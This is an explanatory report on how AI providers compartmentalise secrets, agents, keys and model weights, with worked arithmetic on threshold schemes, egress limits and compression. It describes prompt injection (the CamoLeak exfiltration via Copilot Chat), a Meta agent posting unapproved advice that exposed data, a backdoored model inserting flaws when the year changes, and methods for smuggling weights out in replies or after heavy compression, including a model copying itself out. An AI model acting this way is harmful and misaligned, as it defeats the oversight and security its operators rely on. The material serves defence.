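An assistant that searches with the requester's permissions also exposes every mistake in those permissions. OpenAI's data platform held 70,000 datasets when Xu and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and 90,000 by May, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026). In a collection that size, a sensitive table accidentally opened to all of the roughly 4,000 internal users might go unnoticed for years, but an assistant could find it in minutes. A provider should look for such tables before turning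 on the assistant.

Xu and colleagues list internal codenames among the things their agent can look up. This is convenient for new staff, but it would defeat the purpose of ISL3's secret list of codewords if the assistant could read that list.

### Giving agents their own access

An agent that does more than answer questions should have its own identity, so that the logs show whether a person or an agent acted. But this identity may give users access to things they couldn't otherwise reach. The Agent Stack's newsletter *The Data Agent Stack* calls an agent that does this a "privilege bridge" and describes two ways to avoid creating one. The agent can use credentials delegated by the user, or it can use its own identity while a separate system checks every operation, including who asked for it, what data it involves and where the result will go. In a design from Truto, a software vendor, the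 agent gets a short-lived token that works only on behalf of one person.

A stricter rule applies least privilege to the agent too, giving it only the subset of the requester's permissions that the task requires. Suppose the data researcher can read datasets A, B and C, and asks an agent to count the duplicates in B. If the agent has all her permissions and an attacker takes control of it, all three datasets are exposed. If the agent can read only B, and only until the count is finished, the attacker gets much less.

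Attackers can take control of an agent without stealing a password by hiding instructions in text that it will read, a technique called *prompt injection*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration that attackers could use this technique on GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. Checking the victim's permissions would not have helped, because the victim was allowed to read the code and keys. A provider also needs to restrict where an agent can send data. For example, an agent that reads restricted files and can search the web could put part of a secret into a search query.

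It also matters where an answer goes inside the company. OpenAI's data agent is available in Slack, where everyone in a channel can read an answer posted there. If only one member of the channel has access to ALPINE, the software should check that every member is allowed to read the answer.

An agent can cause a leak between compartments without reading the leaked data. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported that an agent's unapproved action at Meta led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees not authorised to see it. According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, an engineer had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong, and the data stayed open to unauthorised engineers for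 almost two hours. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to Mann and said that no user data was mishandled. Requiring a second person to approve any change that widens access might have prevented the exposure, but limiting what the agent could read probably would not have.

Agents also keep notes. OpenAI's data agent saves corrections and useful details as memories, either for one user or for everyone. Many of these are harmless, such as the right way to filter the results of an experiment. But a shared memory about an ALPINE dataset could reveal part of the dataset to someone in SUMMIT who has never opened it. Xu and colleagues don't say whether a memory keeps the restrictions of the data it came from. Memories should keep those restrictions, and agents in different compartments shouldn't share a memory or a folder where they can leave files for one another.

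Logs need the same separation, because they often contain the full text of prompts and answers. A provider can keep that text inside the compartment and send only the time, the account and the compartment's codeword to a central log, although this gives auditors less information.

### Models trained on restricted documents

Retrieval keeps documents outside the model, so a provider can withdraw a document or deny it to some users. Training mixes their contents into the weights, where file permissions no longer apply. Fortune (2026) warns that the right prompts could extract the contents of any confidential file in a model's training data, which is especially serious for intelligence agencies that share secrets on a strict need-to-know basis. "Any" is probably too strong, since models reproduce text that appeared many times in training far more reliably than text that appeared once. But a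 provider can't easily predict what a model will reproduce, and can't delete one document from the weights as it would delete a file.

The safe assumption is that anyone who can prompt a model can learn what was in its training data. If a company trains an assistant on files from both ALPINE and SUMMIT, only people with access to both should be able to use it. At ISL5 nobody has access to both, so nobody would be allowed to use the assistant.

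Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that, as early as ISL2, the company should review any use of sensitive documents for training and deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary as the documents. The simplest way to comply is to train a general assistant on material that all its users may see, and to supply restricted documents through retrieval. If retrieval doesn't work well enough, the company can train a separate version for each compartment, but each version is another set of weights that somebody could steal.

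Attackers may also tamper with training data to get secrets out. Security staff at leading AI companies worry that someone could plant examples that teach a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, then copy secrets to a less secure place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic in which a model inserted security flaws into the code it wrote when the year in its prompt changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment didn't involve theft, but it gives providers a reason to control who can add to the training data as well as which secrets go into it.

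## Separating keys and credentials

Many of the boundaries described so far depend on keys. At ISL4, an intruder on SUMMIT's servers can't read ALPINE's files without ALPINE's keys. If one stolen password opens the place where the company keeps both teams' keys, encrypting their files separately achieves very little.

The damage from a theft depends on what the stolen secret is for.

| Secret | Purpose | What a thief can do with it |
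|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Makes files unreadable without it | Read every file it protects, after getting a copy of the encrypted file |
| Signing key | Marks a login token or software release as genuine | Forge tokens or releases that every system trusting the key will accept |
| Service credential | Lets one program use another | Anything that program may do, until the credential expires or the provider cancels it |
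| Customer's API key | Lets a customer's software send requests to a model | Send requests at the customer's expense, and perhaps use files or specially trained models the customer keeps with the provider |

The signing key is often the worst of these to lose. A *token* is a small piece of data that identifies its holder to a service, which accepts it if the signature is right. Someone with the signing key can make a token for the chief executive without knowing the password. Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that the attack is hard to detect because the forgeries look legitimate.

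A stolen signing key also casts doubt on things the company signed long before the theft. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) gives the example of a message signed on day 1 with a key stolen on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message if they had it before day 15, but the signature alone no longer proves much. An AI provider that signs its software and model files would have to check each one in the same way.

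Barker and Barker's document is NIST's proposed revision of its general guidance on keys. NIST's publication list, *Key Management*, still showed it as a draft in April 2026, with the 2020 edition as the latest final version. The draft advises using each key for only one purpose, which limits the damage if a key is stolen and avoids conflicts over how long to keep it. For example, a company that uses one key both to sign messages and to decrypt stored files should destroy the key when its signing period ends, but must keep it for as long as it needs the files.

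Customers' API keys are less dangerous, but there are far more of them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends encryption and a secret manager, software that stores keys and controls access to them. This suits keys that the provider's own programs have to present to other services. The provider can store each customer's key only as a *hash*, a scrambled version that can be used to check the key but can't practically be turned back into it, so a thief who copies the hashes can't use them to log in.

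### Envelope encryption

The usual way to encrypt model weights is *envelope encryption*, in which one key encrypts the file and a second key encrypts the first. A *key-management system* stores the second key and controls who may use it. Ideally, it keeps that key in a *hardware security module*, a device that can use a key without releasing it. These modules protect keys best, but they are not built to encrypt terabytes of weights, so a separate key encrypts the file.

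Storing a research team's model would take four steps:

1. The storage program asks the key-management system for a new *data key*, which it will use for this file alone.
2. The key-management system returns two copies of the data key. One is readable, and the other is encrypted under the research compartment's *master key*.
3. The program encrypts the file with the readable copy, then erases that copy.
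4. The program stores the encrypted file next to the encrypted data key.

To open the file later, a program sends the encrypted data key to the key-management system. If the program's account has permission, the system uses the master key to decrypt the data key and sends the decrypted data key back. The program then uses it to decrypt the file. The master key stays in the hardware throughout.

Suppose the research compartment holds two model files, and a test compartment holds a file of questions and a file of answers. Each file has its own data key, and each compartment has its own master key. In the next table, the thief has already copied all four encrypted files and their encrypted data keys.

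| What the thief also gets | What the thief can read |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Nothing |
| One model's data key | That model |
| The research master key | Both models |
| The test master key | The questions and the answer key |
| An account that may use the research master key | Both models, if the thief acts before the provider blocks the account |
| A server that is running one model | That model, and anything else the server's account may open |
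| The account that administers the key-management system | All four files |

The research master key and an account that may use it expose the same two models, but losing the key is much worse. A thief with the key can decrypt the files on their own computers without the provider seeing. A thief with only the account must send each encrypted data key to the key-management system, which can log requests, limit how many it answers per hour, and refuse them once someone raises the alarm. This is the main reason for keeping master keys in hardware. Barker and Barker also recommend that people never see readable keys, that such keys exist for as short a time as possible, and that a log record each access to them.

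One goal of key management is that losing one key should expose as little data as possible. Adding more data keys doesn't always help. Splitting a model's weights into 1,000 files, each with its own key, gains little because the server that runs the model needs every key. Separate keys help more with evaluation data, since someone who marks chemistry answers doesn't need to open the biology answers.

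Encrypting stored files does not protect weights in use, because the server has to hold them in readable form. Some providers may be able to release the keys for weights only to hardware that proves which software it is running.

### Separate keys under one administrator

The administrator in the example could open everything even if the two master keys were in different devices in different cities. Anyone who controls the permissions for both keys can add an account to both lists and then ask the key-management system to decrypt the data keys, without stealing either master key.

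The provider therefore counts as having only one compartment. The administrator's account is part of the control plane, and giving each compartment its own key does not reduce the chance of losing everything through that account.

A better arrangement puts each compartment's key-management system in a separate cloud account, whose administrators have no rights in the others. The provider then has to check for shared systems that control several of these accounts. Companies often group their cloud accounts under one organisation, and whoever runs the organisation may be able to take over an account inside it. The accounts may also use the same login service, and an attacker who controls that service can log in as any of the administrators. Similarly, an attacker who controls a shared deployment system can change the software in every account it deploys to.

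Removing every shared layer is expensive and probably not worth it for most compartments, but I expect it is for the keys to a provider's best model.

Dividing duties within each account also helps. The person who controls access to a key should not be able to use it. That person could still grant access to a second account they control, so changes to access should require a colleague's approval and trigger an alert.

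### Credentials that expire

Service credentials are easier to contain than master keys because a provider can make them expire quickly. A program proves its identity to a token service, receives a credential that lasts an hour, and automatically gets a new one when it expires. If a thief finds one in an old log file, it has probably expired. A credential copied at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour credential and 45 days for a 90-day one.

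Credential expiry gives less protection against an intruder who controls the program's machine, because they can collect a new credential every hour. An hour is also enough time to copy an answer key.

People can have temporary access too. Suppose 20 engineers each need to inspect a restricted model file about four times a month, for two hours each time. With permanent access, their accounts can open the file for a combined 175,200 hours a year. If each engineer requests access for one task at a time, the total falls to 1,920 hours, or about 1.1%. The risk falls by less than this, because a thief who has an engineer's account can also request access. But somebody may notice that the request is suspicious, for example because the engineer is on holiday.

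*Two-person approval* means that a second person has to agree before the access begins. A large pool of approvers makes it easier to get approval at night, but it removes much of the protection. Suppose a thief controls one engineer's account and has a 5% chance of also controlling each other account, independently of the rest. If only one named colleague can approve the request, the thief has a 5% chance of being able to approve it. If any of the other 19 engineers can, the chance is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%.

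The approver also needs enough information to decide whether to refuse. A request should name the file, the task and the time limit, and it should reach the approver on a device the requester doesn't control. Someone who receives 50 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

Staff need access even when the approval system is down, so many organisations keep an emergency account that skips the usual checks. This makes the account worth stealing. The provider should keep the account's credentials offline, alert several people whenever anyone uses it, and replace the credentials after each use.

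### Splitting a key among several holders

Software usually enforces two-person approval, so whoever controls the software can switch the requirement off. A *threshold scheme* enforces approval mathematically instead, by dividing a key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can use it together.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. For a scheme in which three of five holders must act, suppose the key is the number 7. The provider picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes the formula:

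f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The first holder's share is f(1), which is 12. The other four receive 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three shares are enough to work out the curve, and the key is its value at zero. The first three holders can calculate this directly:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two shares are not enough, because many curves pass through any two points, and these curves have different values at zero. Real schemes use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

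When the key is put back together, one machine briefly holds all of it, and an intruder on that machine can copy it and never need the holders again. With *threshold signing*, the holders produce a signature without reassembling the key. In a toy version, the signature is the key multiplied by the message. If the message is 10, the first three holders send 360, −630 and 340, which are their terms in the sum above multiplied by 10. These add up to 70, which is the key, 7, times 10, and no holder has revealed a share directly. The toy version isn't secure, because anyone could divide by 10 to recover the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse.

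Holders can also decrypt a data key together without rebuilding the master key. The data key is then readable on the machine that opens the file, so this protects the compartment's other files more than the one being opened. No threshold scheme stops three holders from approving a request that an attacker has disguised as routine.

The odds for three of five holders are easy to calculate. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of compromise, an attacker gets at least three shares with probability:

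10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Legitimate use fails if at least three holders are unavailable. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

A single holder would have a 5% chance of compromise and be unavailable 10% of the time, so the scheme lowers both risks. Changing the threshold lowers one risk but raises the other.

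| Holders who must act | Attacker succeeds | Legitimate use fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The attacker's odds depend heavily on whether the holders are independent. If all five keep their shares on laptops that one administrator manages, and that administrator's account has a 1% chance of compromise, the attacker's chance rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Holders should have different administrators and equipment, and preferably should not all attend the same offsite.

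An attacker can also steal shares gradually, taking one this year and two more next year. The holders can periodically replace their shares with new ones for the same key, so that shares stolen before a replacement don't work with those stolen after it. Another reason to replace shares, according to Barker and Barker, is that a key kept in the same memory for a long time can leave a lasting physical trace.

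Threshold schemes in which people hold the key shares suit rare actions, such as restoring a master key from backup or authorising a new signing key. They are too slow for a model server that restarts at night and would need three people to respond. For routine work, servers in separate cloud accounts can hold the shares instead, though they will approve any request their software allows.

### Replacing keys

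*Rotation* means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. It limits how much data one key protects and how long a thief can use that key. Barker and Barker suggest using a signing key for at most one to three years and then destroying it. They suggest replacing a master key after a day or a week if it encrypts a very large number of data keys in a short time, and after up to two years if it encrypts only a few. They describe these periods as rough guidelines, based more on the chance that somebody gets at the key than on the strength of the encryption.

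Envelope encryption lets a provider change its master key without re-encrypting the model. If a two-terabyte model is stored in 1,000 files, each encrypted with its own 32-byte data key, the provider only has to re-encrypt the data keys, which total about 32 kilobytes.

Changing only the master key is fine for routine rotation but not after a theft. Suppose a thief copies the master key and the encrypted data keys in May, and the provider changes the master key in June. The data keys are still the same, and the thief can already read them, so the thief could decrypt any model files stolen in July. The provider needs to create new data keys and re-encrypt all two terabytes, and even this does not protect any files the thief copied in May.

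Old encryption keys also remain dangerous after rotation, because the provider needs them to read old files. Barker and Barker treat encryption and decryption as separate uses of a key. A master key might encrypt new data keys for up to two years and then only decrypt old ones for up to three more. A thief who finds an old key can use it until the provider has re-encrypted the old files and destroyed the key.

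Rotating keys more often isn't always safer. Barker and Barker warn that each manual change risks exposing a key, so a few careful changes may be better than many careless ones. Mistakes can also lock out legitimate users. The obvious answer is to automate rotation, but Microsoft had done so for only some of its keys when it suffered a major key theft.

### Storm-0558

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading US officials' email with login tokens it had forged. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts.

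The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. The key still worked about seven years after it was created. Microsoft rotated its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped rotating them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated rotation for business accounts but hadn't yet done so for consumer ones, and staff received no alerts about the age of active keys.

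Even so, a consumer key should not have opened business or government mailboxes, which had separate keys. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where software could look up the signing keys for both kinds of account, but it hadn't adequately updated its token-checking code to tell the two kinds of key apart. Business email therefore accepted tokens that the group had signed with the consumer key.

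Together, the two mistakes gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Normal rotation would have made the key invalid by 2023. Even without rotation, a proper check of the key's scope would have kept the group out of the government's business accounts.

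The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, using an alert its staff had written and detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to find that the intruders were using forged tokens. It had to revoke the key and clear data saved in other systems that would have kept the forged tokens working. After that, only the intruders would still try to use the key, which helped Microsoft trace them.

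Nobody has publicly established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said in an article that the key had probably leaked in a *crash dump*, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which staff had moved to a less secure network. It later found that it had no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the article until March 2024. Its leading explanation was still an operational error of this general kind.

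Microsoft also suspected a link to the group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network through an engineer's compromised device, but had no direct evidence. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, it was still not known whether the group had taken other keys. A company that doesn't know how a key got out can't be sure that the replacement is safe.

An AI provider could make the same mistake with scope. Suppose its test system and its weight store use different signing keys, but the weight store accepts any signature from a key on the company's central list. Someone who steals the test system's key can then forge a token for the weights. The weight store should check that the key is approved for signing weight-store tokens, that the token is meant for the weight store, and that it hasn't expired. The provider can test this by presenting a valid test-system token to the weight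 store and confirming that the store refuses it.

### Limiting what a forged token can do

Other cloud companies had defences that Microsoft lacked. Google relies as far as possible on *stateful tokens*, which it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token fails, even if its signature is valid, because it isn't in the database. This method requires a lookup whenever somebody presents a token, and it doesn't work for outside services that rely on the cloud company's login system. An intruder who can write to the database could also add a forged token.

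Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys for each user or role, and derives narrower signing keys from them. Each signature authorises one action, so a thief who intercepts a request can at most repeat it. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys for signing requests. A provider that gives each compartment its own signing key can lose one without losing the others, unless the same administrator controls them all.

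The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends frequent automatic key rotation, for example monthly, which is much stricter than Barker and Barker's maximum for signing keys. The stricter schedule seems right for a key that can open many compartments, as long as the automation is reliable and someone gets an alert if it fails.

It also recommends that all of a company's services check tokens with the same software library. One flaw in that library could open every compartment at once. But with many libraries there are more places to get the check wrong, and Microsoft found that having several made the repair slower and more complicated. A shared library with careful tests of scope is probably the better choice for most providers.

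Logs of access to a key need to be kept longer than the key itself. Microsoft didn't have the records to determine when its signing key was stolen, and the Cyber Safety Review Board now wants companies to keep access logs for each signing key while it is active and for at least two years afterwards.

Official guidance is still being developed. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) offers draft recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from NIST's general security catalogue for AI companies. The review of the Microsoft theft had asked NIST to update the same catalogue to address attacks on cloud logins. RAND designed its adapted controls so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to twelve months.

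## Limiting and separating copies of model weights

Separate keys can't protect weights while a model is running, so a provider also has to limit how many places hold a full copy. Each place that runs the model needs all the weights, because producing a word takes calculations in every layer. Many large models use only some of their weights for each word, but the next word may need different ones, so the servers keep all of them ready. A provider that runs one model in its research cluster, on a separate service for its own staff, and on a public API in three regions has at least five full copies, not counting backups.

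### Counting the copies

RAND's baseline controls include keeping a central inventory of the models in use and storing weights only on secure servers, not on local devices. The inventory should also cover copies that nobody is using, since these are the easiest to forget.

| Copy | What a thief gets | How to have fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training | Nearly the finished model if it is a late one, a weaker model if it is early | Delete most of them when training ends |
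| Backup | The finished model | Keep one or two |
| Fine-tuned version | Most of the original's abilities, plus whatever the extra training added | Store only the changes, and apply them where the original already runs |
| Compressed version for cheaper use | Nearly the same model in a smaller file | Delete it when the service stops using it |
| Version without safeguards | The same abilities, with no safety training to remove | Run it in one place only |

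A training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours for 90 days produces 540 checkpoints. Keeping only the last three and one from each week would leave about 16. If all 540 are in the same storage account, this reduces the risk less than proportionally, because a thief who gets in needs only the best one. A forgotten checkpoint on a test server may be more dangerous than 500 in a guarded store. When the provider retires a copy, it should also destroy the data key that decrypts it, so that any leftover duplicate is unreadable.

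RAND's controls also call for regular backups as a defence against theft. This is odd, because a backup protects against losing the weights but gives a thief another copy to steal. One or two backups are probably enough for a finished model, if restoring them takes several people.

Two products with different names may use the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 with the same weights as Mythos 5, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has more *classifiers*, which block dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Someone who stole the weights of either could run them without the classifiers. The servers that run Fable 5 therefore need the same protection as those that run Mythos 5, even though the public can use Fable 5.

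Fine-tuned versions of a model also share most of their value. One common method leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small file of changes, perhaps 1% of the size. This avoids making another full copy, but the small file is easy to steal, and a thief who already has the original weights needs only that file to get the fine-tuned version. A thief with versions from before and after safety training can also compare them, which may make the training easier to undo.

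A provider can avoid making some copies of a model's weights by not releasing the model. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had no plans to release a stronger system, "Model 2", externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model doesn't need copies on servers for the public, though it may still have copies for research and internal use.

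### Returning answers instead of weights

Most people who work with a model don't need its weights. Someone testing whether it refuses dangerous requests only has to send prompts and read the replies. A researcher who wants to fine-tune it can submit training data and settings to a service, which runs the training where the weights are stored and returns a name the researcher can use to prompt the new model. Even someone studying the model's internal calculations can often submit an experiment and receive a summary of the results.

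These services reduce the number of accounts that can read the weights and let several teams use one copy. But an interface can still leak information about the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its API. Other attackers train a new model on the original's replies, although the copy usually performs much worse. An interface for internal experiments needs particular care, because a large enough "summary" of the model's internals could contain the weights.

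### Weight enclaves

A *weight enclave* is a separate network for the machines that need direct access to weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for withstanding top-priority state operations, centres on these enclaves. It places them inside a wider research network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals take place in the enclaves. Everything else, including experiments that the model itself writes, stays outside them.

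Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. Researchers can't use interactive coding tools there, which would be a big change for those used to running a line of code, looking at the result and trying another. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must have the highest of the standard's five clearance levels.

Each enclave must be in a single building and can't have direct network links to other enclaves, so staff move large files between them on encrypted drives. This works for delivering a finished model but is a serious problem for training one across several sites, which normally exchange updates far too often to carry them on drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this idea speculative and list the problem as an open question.

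A provider facing less capable attackers can use a similar layout without special buildings by putting training, research and public service in separate cloud accounts. As with the ten copies considered earlier, separation doesn't protect a model stored in all three.

Enclaves help most when they hold different models. A provider could keep its newest model in the research enclave for months and put only released models in the public one, so a breach of the public API would expose only those. Staff who want to use the newest model can send prompts to the research enclave instead of running a copy elsewhere. Combining research and public service in one enclave would also avoid an extra copy, but it would let requests from the public into the place where the provider keeps its most valuable work.

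### Releasing keys only to approved software

Suppose an intruder takes over a server that is allowed to open the weights, and installs a program that copies them to disk. *Remote attestation* can stop this by making the server's chips prove what software they have loaded before they receive the key. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip, where software can't read it.
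2. As the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The key-management system sends it a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint.
4. The key-management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the system encrypts the weights' data key so that only this chip can open it.

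The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old proof. The intruder's copying program changes the fingerprint, so the key never arrives. In the design from Thiergart and colleagues, the weights also stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip. The chip blocks the server's main processor from reading its memory, so someone with full control of the rest of the server still couldn't read the weights.

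Attestation shows which software started, but approved software may contain a flaw. An intruder may also be able to combine several permitted operations into a theft that none of them would allow on its own. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Possible solutions include checking that operations run in an approved order and allowing only larger, pre-verified blocks of code.

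The chips also offer incomplete protection. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Their draft would have the AI chip do both itself. They also note that commercial makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the main processor, but a provider can't add such a feature to chips it has already bought.

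The list of approved software is part of the control plane. Anyone who can change it can approve a program that steals the weights, so changing it should require at least two people. The list is easier to maintain for a public service than for research, where the code may change several times a day and each change produces a new fingerprint.

Experts want more work on protecting model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and other fields. Hardware protection for weights, code and data in use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. These rankings reflect opinions about importance and don't show that either measure works.

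### Splitting a model between administrators

A provider can also put the first half of a model's layers in one cloud and the second half in another, with different administrators. If each half has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. With two full copies at the same risk, the chance of losing at least one would be 9.75%. A login service shared by both clouds would remove much of this benefit.

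Splitting makes the model slower. Suppose it normally takes 20 milliseconds to produce a *token* (a word or part of a word), and a round trip between the clouds takes 10 milliseconds. Each token then takes 30 milliseconds, so the speed falls from 50 tokens a second to 33. If the clouds instead held alternate layers of a 100-layer model, each token would need 50 round trips, and the speed would fall to about two tokens a second. Splitting also means that the service stops whenever either cloud fails.

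The two halves of a split model need a fast connection between them. If the first half sends 16,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token, and the service produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users, the link carries 320 MB a second. An intruder with access to both ends could send half of a one-terabyte model across it in about 26 minutes, so the provider can't rely on a slow connection to keep the halves apart.

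Half a model still has some value to a thief, who could train replacements for the missing layers, probably at a lower cost than training the whole model from scratch.

Splitting each weight into two parts that are meaningless on their own, and storing them in separate clouds, would prevent a breach of one cloud's storage from exposing the weights. Suppose one weight is 7, and the provider stores 12 in one cloud and −5 in the other. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the clouds calculate 36 and −15, which add up to 21. Neither cloud's number reveals the weight, but anyone who sees both the input and the result can recover it by dividing 21 by 3. The same attack works on a real layer with enough inputs and results, so the clouds also have to hide these from each other. The cryptography needed to do that is far too slow for serving a large model to the public.

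Most providers are better off keeping one well-guarded copy of the weights than splitting the model between two cloud companies. Splitting makes more sense if the provider doesn't fully trust either company and can accept a slower service.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It relies on a model's weights being much larger than its replies. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB, which would take 11.6 days to send at 1 MB a second. A thief who could compress the weights tenfold would need about 28 hours.

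The extra time is useful only if somebody notices the theft. If the provider has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, the chance that it misses the whole transfer is about 55% (0.95^11.6) for uncompressed weights and about 94% for compressed weights. A provider that relies on an egress limit therefore needs good monitoring and somebody with the authority to disconnect the network at any hour.

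Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the servers can't raise it. They don't specify a number, because it depends on the model's size and on the attacker. They note that the method fails if the model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out. To save capacity, a provider can process results inside the enclave and send out only what people need, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from replies.

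A popular service needs a lot of outbound capacity even for text. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, the provider sends out about 3 TB a day, or 35 MB a second on average. A thief who could use all of this capacity could send the one-terabyte model in eight hours. Dividing the service among 35 enclaves, each limited to 1 MB a second, raises the time to 11.6 days for someone who controls only one of them. But someone who controls all 35 can send a different part of the model from each and still finish in eight hours.

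Exceptions to the transfer limit are dangerous too. Sending a new one-terabyte model to another region at 1 MB a second would take about 12 days, so staff will want to raise the limit. Raising it to 1 GB a second would cut the delivery to 17 minutes, but a thief could then copy the model just as quickly. Moving the model on encrypted drives is slower and more annoying, but it doesn't require raising the limit.

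An egress limit might also stop an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues count as an insider threat. It doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and it gives very little protection to small files such as the fine-tuning changes. At 1 MB a second, someone could send out a 10 GB file in less than three hours.

### How far a thief can compress weights

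Providers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights so far that the model doesn't work at first, then repair it with further training after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this could make the weights. They compressed two open models, briefly trained them again, and measured them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. The compression factors below are relative to ordinary 16-bit weights.

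| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 times | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the second row as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, which slightly overstates the result. Dividing 16 bits by 1.15 gives about 14-fold compression, the score fell by 1.6 points, and the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, which is not a minimal trade-off.

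The larger model got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, partly because they could shrink Llama-3-70B's weights by a factor of 160 while keeping the values close to the originals. But they didn't run full evaluations on this model, so the result doesn't show that a thief could turn the compressed file back into a good model.

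The tenfold compression in the earlier example starts from one-byte (8-bit) weights, so it leaves 0.8 bits per weight, which is between the two strongest settings for the smaller Qwen model. Tenfold is a reasonable assumption for planning, though a thief might have to accept a worse model. Going from 8 bits to 1.15 would shrink the file by a factor of only about seven, and the transfer would take about 40 hours.

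Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if all outgoing data had to look like normal replies. In their scenario, an intruder who has taken over the server hides pieces of the weights in replies to accounts he controls. They assumed that the model has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, that the intruder has up to 200,000 accounts, and that a tenth of each reply can carry stolen data. The next table gives the times at those upper limits.

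| What each account receives in a day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters more than compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, the text-only theft has almost no chance of success without compression and an 83% chance with it. That detection rate is an assumption, and the scenario doesn't account for the possibility that a more active thief is easier to detect. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the software that generates images and sound, so that the servers holding the weights send out little data.

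They also tried three changes to the weights themselves:

- Extra training made a model harder to compress, but only by 3% to 10%.
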